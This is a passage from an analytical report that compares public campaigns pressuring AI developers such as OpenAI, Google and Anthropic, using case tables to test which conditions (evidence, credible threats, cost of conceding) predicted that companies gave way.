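| British parliamentarians' letter (Google) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Objections to dropping the weapons pledge (Google) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
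| Pentagon's ultimatum (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Right to Warn letter (several developers) | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Pause letter (all developers) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| London hunger strike (Google) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Each of the six conditions was present in at least one failure, so none was sufficient on its own. Only undeniable evidence was present in every success, so it is the only one that may have been necessary. This result may be misleading, because a company that gives way quietly, before anyone publishes evidence, rarely leaves a public record.

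These rules don't allow for a condition that makes success more likely without guaranteeing it. In *Quality Meets Quantity*, the political scientist Sekhon therefore recommends comparing how often an outcome occurs with a condition and without it. Barbara Geddes had used a set of cases to reject the theory that foreign threats cause social revolutions. Sekhon found that the same cases support a weaker version of the theory, in which foreign threats only make revolutions more likely.

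The next table makes that comparison for the AI campaigns. It counts partial concessions as giving way and leaves out unclear entries.

| Condition | Gave way when it was present | Gave way when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Undeniable evidence | 9 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Needed a decision | 2 of 3 | 6 of 11 |
| Specific demand | 7 of 13 | 1 of 1 |
| Cheap to concede | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Credible threat | 7 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
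| Broken promise | 1 of 3 | 4 of 8 |

A credible threat is the condition most strongly associated with success. Even if every unclear entry were counted against that association, developers would have given way in 7 of 10 campaigns with a threat and 2 of 5 without one. The same check nearly removes the advantage of a demand that was easy to meet, with developers giving way in 4 of 6 campaigns that made such a demand and 5 of 9 that did not. A specific demand may well help, but nearly all these campaigns made one, including every campaign that failed. There is no sign that a broken promise helped.

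Whenever outsiders succeeded in changing a developer's conduct, they had undeniable evidence and either a demand that was easy to meet or a credible threat. This is close to Stokke's result. Neither combination guaranteed success, since the parliamentarians failed with evidence and an easy demand, and the Pentagon failed with evidence and a credible threat.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 campaigns over AI, most of them against public bodies or companies that aren't frontier developers. It concluded that strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another; a strong coalition, for example, can't replace an enforceable law. The Gemini case suggests an exception for demands that are easy to meet, since Google published a fuller report even though no court or regulator was likely to force it to.

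### The attorneys general and the British parliamentarians

The attorneys general of California and Delaware and the parliamentarians who wrote to Google all made specific demands. OpenAI agreed to the attorneys general's terms. Google accepted none of the three demands about safety reporting in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), although meeting them would have been much less of a burden than the attorneys general's terms were for OpenAI.

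The most important difference is what each company still needed. OpenAI wanted to complete a restructuring on which half of a $40 billion investment depended. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the final plan. Refusing his conditions would have risked a lawsuit that delayed the money. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro five months before the letter and needed nothing from the people who signed it. Of the 63 signatories PauseAI UK lists, only 14 sat in the House of Commons, and the others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

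The attorneys general also acted earlier and could keep up the pressure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its first plan. She called what followed "a long and intensive negotiation". The parliamentarians, by contrast, sent a letter, which Google could answer with a statement.

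But the parliamentarians and the attorneys general also had different targets, in different countries, and the attorneys general had lawyers and confidential information. Ragin and Sonnett (2004) explain in *Between Complexity and Parsimony* that the ideal comparison is between cases that differ in only one condition. Not For Private Gain is a closer match to the attorneys general than the parliamentarians are, because it asked for several of the same safeguards in the same restructuring but could not block anything. It got a duty to put the mission first only on safety and security, where the attorneys general had written one into their terms. This is good evidence that the power to block mattered, though the two campaigns weren't independent, since Not For Private Gain was lobbying the attorneys general.

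Anthropic refused a specific demand from the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon had set a deadline and controlled a contract that Anthropic wanted. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about a hundredth of the investment at stake for OpenAI, although the threatened blacklisting could cost Anthropic much more. Anthropic also had more to lose by agreeing than OpenAI did, because refusing won it users and public sympathy. OpenAI could accept the states' terms and still get the conventional shares that its investors wanted.

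### The exit agreements and the pause

OpenAI released former staff from their exit agreements, but no developer is known to have paused because of the 2023 letter. Both campaigns got wide coverage, so publicity can't explain the difference.

Some demands were much easier to meet than others. OpenAI could release its former employees from terms in their exit agreements by sending emails, while a six-month pause would have stopped work on the products that developers most depend on. Even a modest risk of losing staff was enough to justify changing the agreements. Only a very large threat could have justified a pause, and the letter's signatories had no such threat to make.

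The two cases differed in more than cost. Vox had obtained signed contracts proving that the practice existed, while the signatories of the pause letter were mainly warning about harm that had not yet happened. OpenAI could also solve its problem alone, but a developer that paused alone would have fallen behind. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harm lay in the future and because its demand conflicted with the industry's commercial plans.

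Google let its Project Maven contract end after employees protested in 2018. In 2021, employees began a boycott over Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, but Google kept the contract. According to Pi and colleagues, the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so giving in would have meant breaking it. Google therefore gave way when doing so was relatively easy, but not when it would have been very expensive. Other things may also have changed between the protests, including how much Google's managers feared their staff.

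A low cost wasn't enough for the hunger strikers in London, because refusing them cost Google little as well.

### Which predictions held

The prediction about cost held up best of the six drawn from other industries. Developers changed notices, contract terms and documents much more readily than they delayed models or gave up products. The main exception is Character.AI, which stopped offering its core product to minors.

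OpenAI's concessions in Italy and to the attorneys general support the prediction that companies concede more when they urgently need an approval, but Anthropic's refusal is evidence against it. The effects of a consumer brand or a recent scandal remain untested, because most of the companies targeted had well-known products and were already facing criticism.

Journalists and employees exposed many of the problems, as predicted, but families found conversations on their children's phones, and Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. Officials seem to be more important once a problem is known. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found formal investigations in 357 AI incidents, about a third of those it examined. Regulators and other government bodies led 220 of these investigations. Some evidence supports the prediction that employees who give their names will suffer, but OpenAI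 denies that it dismissed the three safety researchers for raising concerns.

Sustained media coverage did not reliably bring success, though it probably works better alongside other kinds of pressure. *Social Protest and Corporate Change* (2016) applied Ragin's method to campaigns against corporations in the 1990s and early 2000s. It found that widespread protest helped activists against highly visible companies when the state supported the activists or the media watched the company closely.

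The evidence on competitors' influence is mixed. Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they withdrew promises, and Sam Altman quickly matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators, although OpenAI then gave them less access. This roughly fits the idea that companies accept burdens more readily when their competitors bear them too. However, no case shows that companies named by critics move further than those not named. By its own account, Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses when critics had publicly named only OpenAI.

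Some concessions lapsed, as predicted. Google withdrew its weapons pledge, and several developers stopped disclosing information they had once given to the transparency index. OpenAI's fairer rules for selling shares survived, perhaps because former employees would notice at once if the company excluded them again. Most of the other concessions are too recent to judge.

### Limits of the comparison

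Lieberson warned that comparisons of a few cases often assume that a cause always has the same effect, that researchers have recorded every case correctly, that each outcome has only one cause, and that causes don't affect one another. None of these assumptions is safe here. One wrong entry in the table could change an important result. For instance, if Google privately feared legal action over its missing report, the table would have no clear case of a developer giving way without a credible threat.

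Some entries may be wrong because it is easy to call a threat credible after the company has given way. Pi and colleagues had a second researcher check each of their 43 cases. The two researchers disagreed on 12, mostly because the first had missed some evidence.

Six of the nine successes involve OpenAI, so the results may reflect how OpenAI's managers respond to criticism or how closely journalists watch the company. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and the fifteen campaigns cover at most fifteen of them. In all three campaigns where a company needed a decision from an outsider, it also faced a credible threat, so the table can't separate the two effects.

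Private pressure is even harder to account for. An investor or a large customer may have privately demanded the same change, and the company would have little reason to disclose it. Developers' own explanations are scarce in public records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 64 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had labelled as responses to incidents. Only five were official responses volunteered by a developer or user of the system. The table overstates the influence of journalists and campaigners if private demands often accompany public ones, and understates it if companies often change a practice as soon as a reporter asks about it and no article appears.
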